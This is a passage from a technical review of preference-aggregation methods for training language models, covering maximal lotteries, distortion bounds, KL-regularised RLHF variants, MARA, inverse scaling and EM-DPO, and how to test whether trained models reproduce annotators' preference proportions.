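Munos and colleagues also argue that a maximal lottery reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle of majorities, and a small number e slightly shifts the sizes of the types. The maximal lottery gives the three responses probabilities of 1/3 + e/2, 1/3 + e/2 and 1/3 − e, while RLHF without a KL penalty gives the first response all the probability. A penalty reduces the contrast. With e = 0.03, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the responses equal probability, RLHF gives them 44%, 24% and 32%. The lottery's diversity also depends on the cycle, because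 a maximal lottery ignores the minority completely when there is a majority winner. Kim and colleagues show this with a population that splits almost evenly.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) reports that, among rules that choose a distribution, only maximal lotteries satisfy a certain pair of consistency axioms. But Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries can fail monotonicity, meaning that a response can lose probability by becoming more popular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, so each gets a third of the probability. If A's lead over B grows to 80 to 20, A and B each fall to 20% and C rises to 60%. B is now a weaker rival, which benefits C most because C beats A.

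Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the result, but Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies can, however close they are. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most work connecting alignment with voting theory treats the alternatives as unstructured, and so doesn't account for which responses are similar.

NLHF optimises a policy against the worst possible opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether such a pessimistic objective is always right for a generative model. Chatbot users don't choose rival policies to defeat the chatbot. However, one guarantee about average reward depends on this pessimism.

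### How much average reward a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure methods by their worst case. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and assume that people choose between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness s (β in the paper). A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, with unlimited comparisons, the method always achieves at least half of that best average.

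The bounds arise because the curve that turns utility gaps into win rates flattens as the gaps grow. At s = 5, a tiny gap raises the win rate above one half by 1.25 times its size, but the largest possible gap, 1, raises it by only 0.493. Relative to their size, small preferences can therefore count 2.53 times as much as large ones (1.25/0.493).

Gölz and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let U(x) be the average utility of x, and let ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s be the slope of a straight line from no gap to the largest gap. Then for any two responses

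(win rate of x against y) − ½ ≤ s × ( ¼ U(x) − ℓ U(y) )

The right-hand side contains only average utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over responses drawn from two policies.

The NLHF bound follows in one step. The NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Put the NLHF policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so ¼ U(NLHF) is at least ℓ U(best), and the distortion is at most

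¼ / ℓ = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

RLHF without a KL penalty chooses the response with the highest Borda count. The Borda winner does well against the alternatives that annotators saw, but not necessarily against the best response. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, first to compare the winner with those alternatives and then to compare the alternatives with the best response. The resulting upper bound is the square of the one for NLHF.

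| Sharpness s | Best response beats worst, for someone with the largest gap | NLHF bound | Borda upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case may be smaller than its upper bound, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is larger than NLHF's, and at least about twice as large when s is large.

When each person makes one comparison, no method can improve on the NLHF bound. Suppose s = 5 and there are many responses. About 19.9% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response zero. The rest give the special response zero and every other response 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so the data can't show which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. A method that chooses one of the others therefore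 gets 2.48 times less average utility than it could have. Smaller utilities for the majority bring this factor closer to the bound of 2.53.

### How a KL limit can mislead RLHF

RLHF can do much worse when training has to stay near a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a construction with three responses, a, b and c. The numbers below are for s = 5.

| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% | Average utility |
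|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Annotators see c about 150 times as often as a or b, so nearly all the data on a and b comes from comparisons with c. In those comparisons, b wins 3.6% of the time because a few people love it, while a wins only 3.2%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a, even though a beats b in 71% of direct comparisons.

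This wouldn't matter if the policy could output c, the best response by far. But if the reference splits its outputs evenly between a and b, and gives c so little probability that the KL limit rules it out, the policy can only shift probability between a and b. RLHF shifts it towards b. In the limit, this yields an average utility of 0.03, a factor of 6.5 below the 0.194 available. With s = 10 and suitable group sizes, the factor is over 300. It grows exponentially with s, while the bound for NLHF is 2.53 at s = 5 and 5.00 at s = 10. NLHF does better because it compares a with b directly.

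A typical KL penalty would prevent most of this particular loss. At s = 5, the fitted reward for b is only 0.03 higher than for a, so at β = 0.1 RLHF would still give 43% of their combined probability to a. Raising b's share to 99% would require a β of about 0.006.

The construction also requires comparison data from a very different source than the reference. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference, which is closer to common practice. They show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, while the NLHF bound still holds.

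### What worst-case bounds cannot show

A method with lower distortion doesn't necessarily do better on a given population. In the 60/40 case without a penalty, NLHF and RLHF both choose A, the response with the lower average reward. Dividing the rewards by 4 to fit the 0–1 scale gives s = 4 and average utilities of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. B's average utility is therefore 1.33 times A's, well within the NLHF bound of 2.07.

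The size of this factor also depends on where zero is set on each person's scale. If everyone in the first group valued both responses 0.5 more, the averages would be 0.6 and 0.7 and the factor would fall to 1.17, although no choice or preference had changed. Average reward is attractive because such shifts don't change how it ranks the responses, but they do change distortion because it is a ratio.

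The bounds don't show how often bad populations occur, and estimating that would require data on real people's utilities. They also treat each prompt separately and assume the policy can take any form. They cover only average utility, and Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient when a population is diverse.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that NLHF's guarantee doesn't hold for groups within the population. In the 60/40 case, the maximal lottery gives the second group a reward of zero.

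### Giving groups different policies

All the aims so far assume that everyone gets the same policy. A chatbot with some information about its users can do better. If it could tell the two groups apart, it could give each its favourite and reach an average reward of 2.8, while no shared policy can exceed 1.6.

Brodkey and colleagues designed a method for this called GLHF, which learns a single policy from one comparison per user and takes the user's group memberships as input. Overlapping groups make the problem harder because someone who belongs to several groups can still get only one policy. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method matches the NLHF bound within every group at once. When nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best possible value. But if membership is unrelated to people's tastes,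 the worst case is no better than NLHF's. Each group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the result with separate ratings. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Coffee is a convenient test case because people rarely object to what others drink. On political questions, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce views they already hold.

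Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives another reason not to build one settlement into a model. RLHF concentrates a model's outputs on what is best under a fixed weighting of aims, which makes the model less useful if the right weighting is uncertain or changes. For example, a policy trained for average reward in the 60/40 case produces A 1.8% of the time. If the first group later turned out to make up 80% of users, the best policy would produce A 99.97% of the time. The drawback of postponing the choice is that somebody has to make it well at the time of use.

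### When models learn from one another

Sometimes preferences combine while several models train, without anyone choosing an aim. Vojnović studies institutions that each align a model to their own preference data while observing the others' models. In each round, each institution trains its model to maximise a quality score minus β times the model's KL divergence from a reference. The reference can be a fixed checkpoint or the weighted geometric mean of the models the institution observes. The score can come from a fixed standard or from comparisons with those models' current responses.

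The resulting rule depends on these two choices. In one of Vojnović's examples, a central model has a reward of 6 for response X and zero for Y, while two outer models each have a reward of 1 for Y and zero for X. A third response never wins. Each outer model gives the central model 20% of its attention, and the central model gives the outer two a combined 60%. The central model's long-run share of attention, which Vojnović calls its influence, is then 25%, and each outer model's is 37.5%.

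- If the references combine and fixed rewards supply the scores, all three models converge on X, because 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 exceeds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.
- If the references combine and the models compare their responses with one another's, they converge on Y. The central model's strong preference can now add at most 0.5 to a win rate, and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 is less than the others' 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17.
- If each model keeps its own fixed reference, the models never fully agree.

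The first rule corresponds to average reward and the second to the maximal lottery, but both use influence instead of population shares. In the 60/40 case, with influence also split 60% to 40%, the first rule would select B and the second would select A.

The result for X holds only if the fixed standard measures rewards. Vojnović's formal model instead defines the standard as a win rate against a fixed opponent, so it can't exceed 1. If that opponent chose evenly among the three responses, the models would converge on Y under this definition too.

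When references combine, a model's weight is its influence divided by its β, so halving β doubles that weight. Influence depends on attention, not on how many people a model represents. If every outer model gives a central one twice as much attention as the central one gives all of them together, the central model has two thirds of the influence, whether there are ten outer models or ten thousand. An error in the central model's reward data, or deliberate manipulation, then has a correspondingly large effect on all the models.

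## Changing the objective to keep minority responses

Raising β keeps minority responses, but it also gives the reference model more weight relative to people's preferences. Several groups of researchers have therefore changed the training objective. They disagree about what the objective should preserve, so a response kept under one new objective can be lost under another.

### Preference matching

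Xiao and colleagues looked for an objective whose optimum is proportional output. They drop the KL penalty and add a bonus, R, that depends on the policy's own probability for each response, so that training maximises

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the score. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every response:

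r(y) + d/dπ [ π R(π) ] = constant

Proportional output means that π(y) = e^r(y) / Z, so r(y) = ln π(y) + ln Z. Substituting this gives

d/dπ [ π R(π) ] = −ln π + constant

Integrating and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −ln π + C + D/π

The constant C adds the same amount to every response's score. The last term, multiplied by π and summed over responses, equals D times the number of responses. Neither affects which policy is best, so −ln π is the only bonus of this kind that works, and its weight must be exactly 1. The average of −ln π over the policy's outputs is the policy's entropy. If preferences split 80/20, the majority's response gets 80% of the outputs, whatever the reference was.

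Xiao and colleagues want this result only for prompts that have no single correct answer, but the bonus applies to every prompt. The bonus also removes the reference's protection against gibberish, which is why OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose above 2,300 in the experiment described earlier. Their conditional version keeps the bonus −ln π where the reference probability is above a threshold and uses the ordinary −ln(π/π_ref) below it.

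These experiments date from 2024 and used small models that were already old. For pairs of sampled responses, Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 after standard RLHF and 1.57 after the conditional version. The conditional version did better, but the match was still poor. For comparison, on a pair that splits 80/20, a policy that always gave the less popular response would have a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61.

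The larger improvement reported for OPT-1.3B, 41%, comes from a run at β = 0.1 in which the rewards were divided by 0.1 before training, so the target was people's odds raised to the tenth power. At β = 1, where the target is people's proportions, the divergence fell by 24%, from 1.17 to 0.89.

The thresholds tested were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which make sense only for single tokens. A 100-token response at a perplexity of 5 has a probability of about 10^−70, far below all three. If the threshold applies to each token, preference matching holds only among texts in which every token meets it. Likely tokens also no longer incur a penalty, which favours long responses. On Llama-2-7B, the average length rose from 108 tokens to 254, and the longest averages in the results were 256. Entropy, which the bonus should increase, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

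### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the policy's entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference (the average of −ln π_ref over the policy's outputs). Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[r(y)] + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Its optimum for two responses is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

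where p is again the share of people who prefer y. Setting α = β gives back standard RLHF. The table shows how often the policy gives the response that 80% prefer, with β fixed at 0.1.

| α | Even reference | 10/90 reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| 0.12 | 99.999% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 1 | 80% | 76.3% |

At α = 1, the model produces each response in proportion to how many people prefer it, apart from a small bias from the reference model. Standard RLHF can't do this with the uneven reference, because at β = 1 it gives the majority's response a probability of only 30.8%.

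The optimum is the standard optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β acts as a sampling temperature for whole responses. Changing this temperature affects how much more probable the top response is than the others, but not which response is most probable.

A large α also shrinks the differences in probability that the new policy inherits from the reference. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if two texts have equal rewards and one is a million times rarer than the other under the reference, it is only about four times rarer under the new policy. Since nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, the true optimum over all possible texts would produce mostly gibberish, as with plain preference matching.

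Yet Slocum and colleagues trained models with α up to 11 times β, and their outputs never became mostly nonsensical. The likely explanation is that they trained with a version of DPO, whose loss is

−E[ ln σ( α ln(π(w)/π(l)) − β ln(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) ) ]

for a winner w and a loser l. This loss compares only responses in the dataset. It never gives the model a reason to make gibberish more likely, so the model keeps most of the fluency it started with. That is fortunate, but it means that the formula for the optimum doesn't describe these models as a whole.

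### What Soft Preference Learning changed in practice

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. On all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised per-token temperature. On six of them, it beat every sampling method they tried, including those that discard unlikely tokens.

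The models also responded 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated how far each response agreed with the statement. Stances varied about as much with α/β = 2 as with DPO at a per-token temperature of 1.4, and more than with ordinary DPO. But some of the high-temperature DPO responses broke down into stray words and bits of code.

In another experiment, models had 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. The results for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, show both the benefit and the drawback.

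| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, per-token temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Variety helps when a model can make several attempts and something checks the answers, but it hurts a user who gets only one answer to an easy problem. On the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set than GSM8K, DPO solved 27.99% within 128 attempts and Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 1.2 solved 31.91%. When both methods also discarded unlikely tokens, DPO did better on GSM8K's hard problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on MATH's.

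Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO made the models' confidence a less reliable guide to whether their answers were right. Raising α/β reversed this and soon made calibration better than the starting model's, with similar accuracy.

None of these tests compares a model's outputs with the proportions in which people hold different views. A model can express a wide range of political stances in the wrong proportions, and calibration on factual questions is weak evidence of how it represents opinions. The settings that worked best for mathematics also produce outputs that are far from proportional. With α = 0.12 and an even reference, a response that 20% of people prefer appears about once in 104,000 outputs. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as α approached 1, and they recommend an intermediate value.

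### Why reversing the KL divergence is not enough

The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence KL(π || π_ref), is known as "mode seeking", and the forward version, KL(π_ref || π), as "mass covering". These labels come from fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it over both. But a language model can represent both peaks, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that what matters then is the shape of the target distribution.

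Two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds under either KL penalty, and at a small β the usual penalty turns even a small reward gap into a huge gap in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., published version, 2026) concludes that common settings tend to concentrate the target distribution on a single high-reward region with either penalty.

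When rewards are unequal, forward KL preserves much more of the minority's response than the usual KL penalty does. With an 80/20 split, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the minority's response makes up 3.5% of outputs under forward KL and one in a million under the usual penalty. As β shrinks, the minority's share falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under the usual penalty.

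*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reasonably treats the choice of divergence as a neglected remedy for lost diversity. The paper studies reasoning tasks, where training often raises a model's accuracy on one attempt but lowers its chance of succeeding within several. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or replace the usual penalty, and reports that they can widen the range of solutions but often destabilise training, which can lower accuracy on single attempts or lead the model to exploit errors in the reward.

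### Equal shares for good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the rewards and leaves the rest of the objective alone. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. A team chooses a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses to a prompt, training picks the one that the reference makes most likely, called the anchor, z. Every good response y then gets the reward

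r(z) + β ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

and the others keep their original rewards. The second term compensates a good response for being rare in the reference. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same probability. With β = 0.1 and two equally good answers at 90% and 10% in the reference, the rarer one gains a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, and the optimum becomes 50/50.

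Under MARA, the size of a majority therefore doesn't affect how outputs are split between responses that clear the threshold. If 80% of people prefer A to B and both clear it, each gets half of the outputs. If only A clears it, B gets one output in a million, as before, when β = 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B. A small change in the threshold can move a minority's response from almost none of the outputs to 50% of them.

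The optimum also gives equal probability to each exact text above the threshold, not to each opinion. If good recommendations of coffee come in a thousand times as many wordings as good recommendations of tea, the optimum recommends coffee a thousand times as often. A strange text that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold gets as much probability as any good answer, because MARA removes the reference model's protection against strange texts where the score is high.

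To test MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both answers about equally often.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to creative questions.

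| Method | Reward from a separate model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version clearly gives a higher number of distinct answers than GRPO or RLOO. Neither version scored higher than GRPO on a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning.

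With MARA, a chemical language model also found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules, depending on the task, but they did not cover a wider range of structures. This fits the formula, which equalises the probabilities of individual outputs and ignores how similar they are.

### Dividing the reward by the response's frequency

When two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio they had in the reference model. It therefore can't explain why training would eliminate one of the answers in the experiment with 1 and 2, unless the reference model had almost done so already. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the training steps.

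They study a policy that chooses among a few outcomes by gradient ascent on average reward. Let a be an outcome's reward minus the current average. The logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

π(i) a(i) − π(j) a(j)

Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a useless one has the remaining 10%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both good answers have an a of 0.1. But the push on each answer is a times its probability, which is 0.06 for the more common good answer and 0.03 for the other, so the more common answer's lead grows.

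Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation, but their derivation has no KL term. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that, with a KL penalty, there is an optimum that gives every response some probability. When β is very small, though, the penalty is weak, and the training steps may matter more than the optimum. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes collapse to the update rule. It proposes a version that moves the policy a fixed distance for a given reward instead of pushing it indefinitely. In tests with neural networks, the policy didn't collapse, but it wasn't clear where it would settle.

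The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability:

E[ r(y) / π(y) ]

Taken literally, this objective is useless. Multiplying by π(y) to compute the average cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the rewards, which no policy can change. It works because training treats the π(y) in the denominator as a fixed number when it calculates each step. The steps are then the same as for maximising

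Σ r(y) ln π(y)

which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes the result, unlike in standard RLHF. For an 80/20 split, a Bradley–Terry reward model might give rewards of 1.39 and 0, and inverse scaling would eliminate the minority's response. Adding 1 to both rewards would give 70.5% and 29.5%. A team can get 80% and 20% by using the shares 0.8 and 0.2 as rewards. With a KL penalty, the result lies between these proportions and the reference model's.

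In the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues added inverse scaling to GRPO and used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers that a program can list in full. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the fraction of valid answers that the trained models produced rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for Boolean programs. But the 44% is the best result among 15 combinations of settings, and doubling the group size with the other setting unchanged lowered it to 26%.

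The molecule results need more caution. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1 good molecule with the existing method and 1,478 with inverse scaling. GX-Chen and colleagues found 5,433 using the same existing method and threshold on a task of the same name. The setups may differ, but Sinha and colleagues seem to have compared inverse scaling with a baseline that barely worked.

Opinions are harder to handle than HypoSpace's puzzles, because training has to estimate each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. In a group of 16 long answers, every text is usually unique, so each has a frequency of 1/16. Dividing the rewards by this frequency multiplies them all by 16, and GRPO's normalisation then cancels that factor. A team therefore has to sort the answers by the opinion they express first. This adds work, but it lets the method balance opinions, unlike MARA,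 which balances wordings.

Sinha and colleagues also cap the scaling so that rare outcomes don't dominate, but the cap can eliminate responses that only a small minority prefers. In their best run on causal graphs, they never divided a reward by less than 0.2. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and 10% prefer B, and the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. B's scaled reward can't exceed 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while A's can't fall below 0.9. Training therefore always favours A, and without a KL penalty B disappears. Under the same conditions, any response that less than a sixth of people prefer would disappear.

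### Training several policies

A team can also stop looking for one reward that fits everybody. EM-DPO, the clustering method that Chidambaram and colleagues tested in the simulation described earlier, trains one policy for each type of person without being told who belongs to which type. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between two steps:

- For each annotator, it calculates how probable their choices would be under each type's current policy, and from this the probability that they belong to each type.
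- It then retrains each type's policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the probability that they belong to that type.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and one type's policy assigns 80% probability to each of an annotator's choices while the other's assigns 40%. The annotator has a 67% chance of belonging to the better-fitting type after one comparison and an 89% chance after three. The method therefore needs data showing which choices came from the same person, and it works better with several choices from each.

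If everyone must share one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into a mixture that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own policy minus the reward it gets from the mixture. As calculated earlier, when 60% of people prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4, minimising the largest loss gives A a third of the outputs. A's share would still be a third if the first type made up 99% of the population.

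If the second type's gap of 4 came only from more consistent choices, the fair mixture would be 50/50, but we can't tell from comparisons whether it did. Like the mixture of group policies discussed earlier, this one tends to miss compromises.

Personalisation avoids the mixture by giving each user a policy suited to them, but the system then needs information about users as well as annotators.

| Approach | What training needs | What the system needs to know about a user |
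|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO with a min-max mixture | Linked choices from each annotator | Nothing |
| EM-DPO with one policy per type | Linked choices from each annotator | Some past choices, or another clue to their type |
| One policy that takes groups as input (GLHF) | One comparison per annotator, with their groups | Their groups |

A system can learn a lot about a user's preferences from even one past choice. In the 60/40 population, a person who picks A has a 98.7% chance of being in the first group, and a person who picks B has an 84.6% chance of being in the second. Suppose a system asks each new user to choose between A and B once, then assumes they belong to the likelier group when answering similar questions. People in the first group get their favourite 88% of the time, and people in the second get theirs 98% of the time. The average reward is 2.63, compared with 2.8 if the system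 knew everyone's group and at most 1.6 for any policy shared by all users.

This example is an easy case because the groups differ sharply and the question separates them well. When people's tastes on one subject poorly predict their tastes on another, the system must ask more questions or it will make more mistakes.

### What each objective preserves

The next table shows response A's share of outputs at the optimum of each shared-policy method, for one example. The reference policy outputs A 10% of the time and response B 90% of the time, and β = 0.1 for every method that has a penalty.

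| Method | 80% prefer A | People split evenly | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 99.999% | 10% | The reference's proportions among equally popular responses |
| RLHF with forward KL | 93.6% | 10% | The same, plus a small share for less popular responses |
| Preference matching | 80% | 50% | People's proportions |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 76.3% | 44.5% | People's proportions, with a slight lean from the reference |
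| Inverse scaling, with shares as rewards and no KL penalty | 80% | 50% | The proportions of the rewards |
| MARA, both responses above the threshold | 50% | 50% | Equal shares for good responses |

Equal shares suit a request such as naming a character, where an answer's popularity is a poor reason to repeat it. They suit a contested question less well when 95% of people agree, because MARA would give the other 5%'s answer half of the outputs if it cleared the threshold. Matching the proportion of people who prefer each answer works better there, if the team accepts proportional output as its aim and the disagreement isn't mostly annotator error. Keeping the reference model's variety is useful mainly when the team has already built the variety it wants into that model.

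Training a separate policy for each type preserves disagreement between types but not within them. If a type splits 80/20 between two responses, and its policy is trained with DPO at β = 0.1 from a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the policy will produce the minority's preferred response about once in a million outputs.

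## Checking whether a trained model behaves as the formula says

In logarithms, the odds formula makes a prediction that a team can test. If a share p of people prefer view A to view B, training should raise the log-odds of A by

ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

whatever the reference model's odds were. A team that can sample both the reference and the trained model can measure this change on prompts where it knows p. If the result doesn't match, the pattern across prompts helps to locate the cause.

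### Setting up the test

To measure the split, a team needs many people to compare actual responses, and these people should come from the same pool as the annotators whose labels trained the model. An opinion poll is a poor substitute because someone who favours a higher minimum wage may still prefer a response that sets out both sides. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the team will usually have to collect more labels. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey, also released Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompts and explained their choices in writing.

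The team then decides which views to count, samples responses from both models and sorts them. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) let models answer survey questions in free text and had a judge model match each answer to one of the survey's options. Free text avoids the known effect of option order on multiple-choice answers. The judge agreed with an expert with a kappa of only 0.66, so many of its matches could be wrong.

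Sorting by embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts by meaning, looks riskier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with these ratings at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences.

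Both models need a sampling temperature of 1 and no filter on unlikely tokens. Top-p, a common filter, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 90%. If a model would answer "yes" 92% of the time and "no" 8% of the time, a top-p setting of 0.9 makes it answer "yes" every time.

The prompts should use the model's chat format, because a test outside it could miss much of the narrowing of the model's outputs. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat outputs, which means it usually put almost all its probability on a single token. On ordinary web text without the chat format, the median was 1.74 nats.

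A model's estimate of what percentage of its answers would take each side may not match the answers it gives, so asking for that estimate is a risky shortcut. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested something similar in *Speak vs. Know*, asking three models to predict a country's opinions on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it had to answer.

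### A worked example

Suppose a team has trained a model at β = 0.1, asked 400 annotators to compare A with B, and drawn 1,000 responses from each model. For counts a and b, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/a + 1/b).

| Source | A | B | Log-odds of A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 240 | 160 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Reference model | 300 | 700 | −0.85 | 0.07 |
| Trained model | 900 | 100 | 2.20 | 0.11 |

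The measured change is 3.04, with a 95% margin of ±0.25. The predicted change is 0.405 / 0.1 = 4.05, but its margin is ±2.0, because dividing by β multiplies the annotators' sampling error by ten. A made up 90% of the model's outputs and the formula predicts 96%, but this prompt alone can't show that anything is wrong. Drawing more responses from the models would hardly help, but repeating the test on 40 such prompts would reduce the margin on the average shortfall to about ±0.3, small enough to detect a shortfall of 1.0.

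The team should check the judge's accuracy before drawing conclusions. If the trained model gives A 96% of the time and the judge mislabels 5% of responses in each direction, the team would count A as 91.5% of the trained model's outputs and 32% of the reference's. They would then measure a change in log-odds of 3.13 instead of 4.05, which is almost the whole shortfall. Judging errors distort the measurement most when one view is rare, so someone should read every response that the judge puts in the rarer group.

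The test works best on close splits. With an even reference and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split should produce about 17 minority responses in 1,000, which is enough to count, but an 80/20 split should produce only one in a million. A team with both models' weights can still estimate such a small share by sampling from the reference instead of the trained model. It computes π(y)/π_ref(y) for each sample that expresses the minority view, adds up these ratios and divides by the total number of samples. The estimate is unreliable if a few responses have very large ratios.

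At β = 0.01, the number of annotators limits what a team can test. On a nearly even split, reducing the standard error of the prediction to 1 takes about 400 annotators at β = 0.1 and about 40,000 at β = 0.01. With β that small, a team can realistically test only whether the policy matches the reward model, not whether it matches people's preferences.

### What the pattern points to

The reward model helps separate the possible causes. Suppose every wording of A in the example scores 0.30 above every wording of B. Dividing by β gives 3.0, which matches the measured change, so training produced the change the formula predicts from the reward, and any error is in the fitted reward. If the gap were 0.41, the reward would match the annotators' preferences, and the shortfall would suggest a problem with the optimisation.

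| Pattern across prompts | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Where people split evenly, the trained model keeps the reference's lean | Reference |
| The change equals people's log-odds divided by β, and the outputs are very one-sided | β |
| The change equals the reward gap divided by β, but the gap differs from people's log-odds | Reward fitting |
| The reward gap equals people's log-odds, but the change differs from the gap divided by β | Optimisation, or the limits of the network |

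In the first two rows, the model behaves as the formula says, so a team that dislikes the result has to change the reference, β or the objective. The last two rows are departures from the formula, and a team using DPO can't tell them apart by looking at one trained model, because DPO has no separate reward model. A change much larger than predicted would suggest that the model has memorised single labels, which make a pair people disagree about look unanimous.

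When rewards vary between wordings, a view's weight depends on the average of e^(r/β) over its wordings, so the team should compare β times the logarithm of that average for each view, not the average scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with the same average for both views but a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. At β = 0.1, the wider spread alone raises A's log-odds by 4.5, more than a 60/40 preference does. A sample of 1,000 is far too small to estimate these averages, because they depend on responses that score four or five standard deviations above the mean. Prompts that ask for one-sentence answers should reduce the problem.

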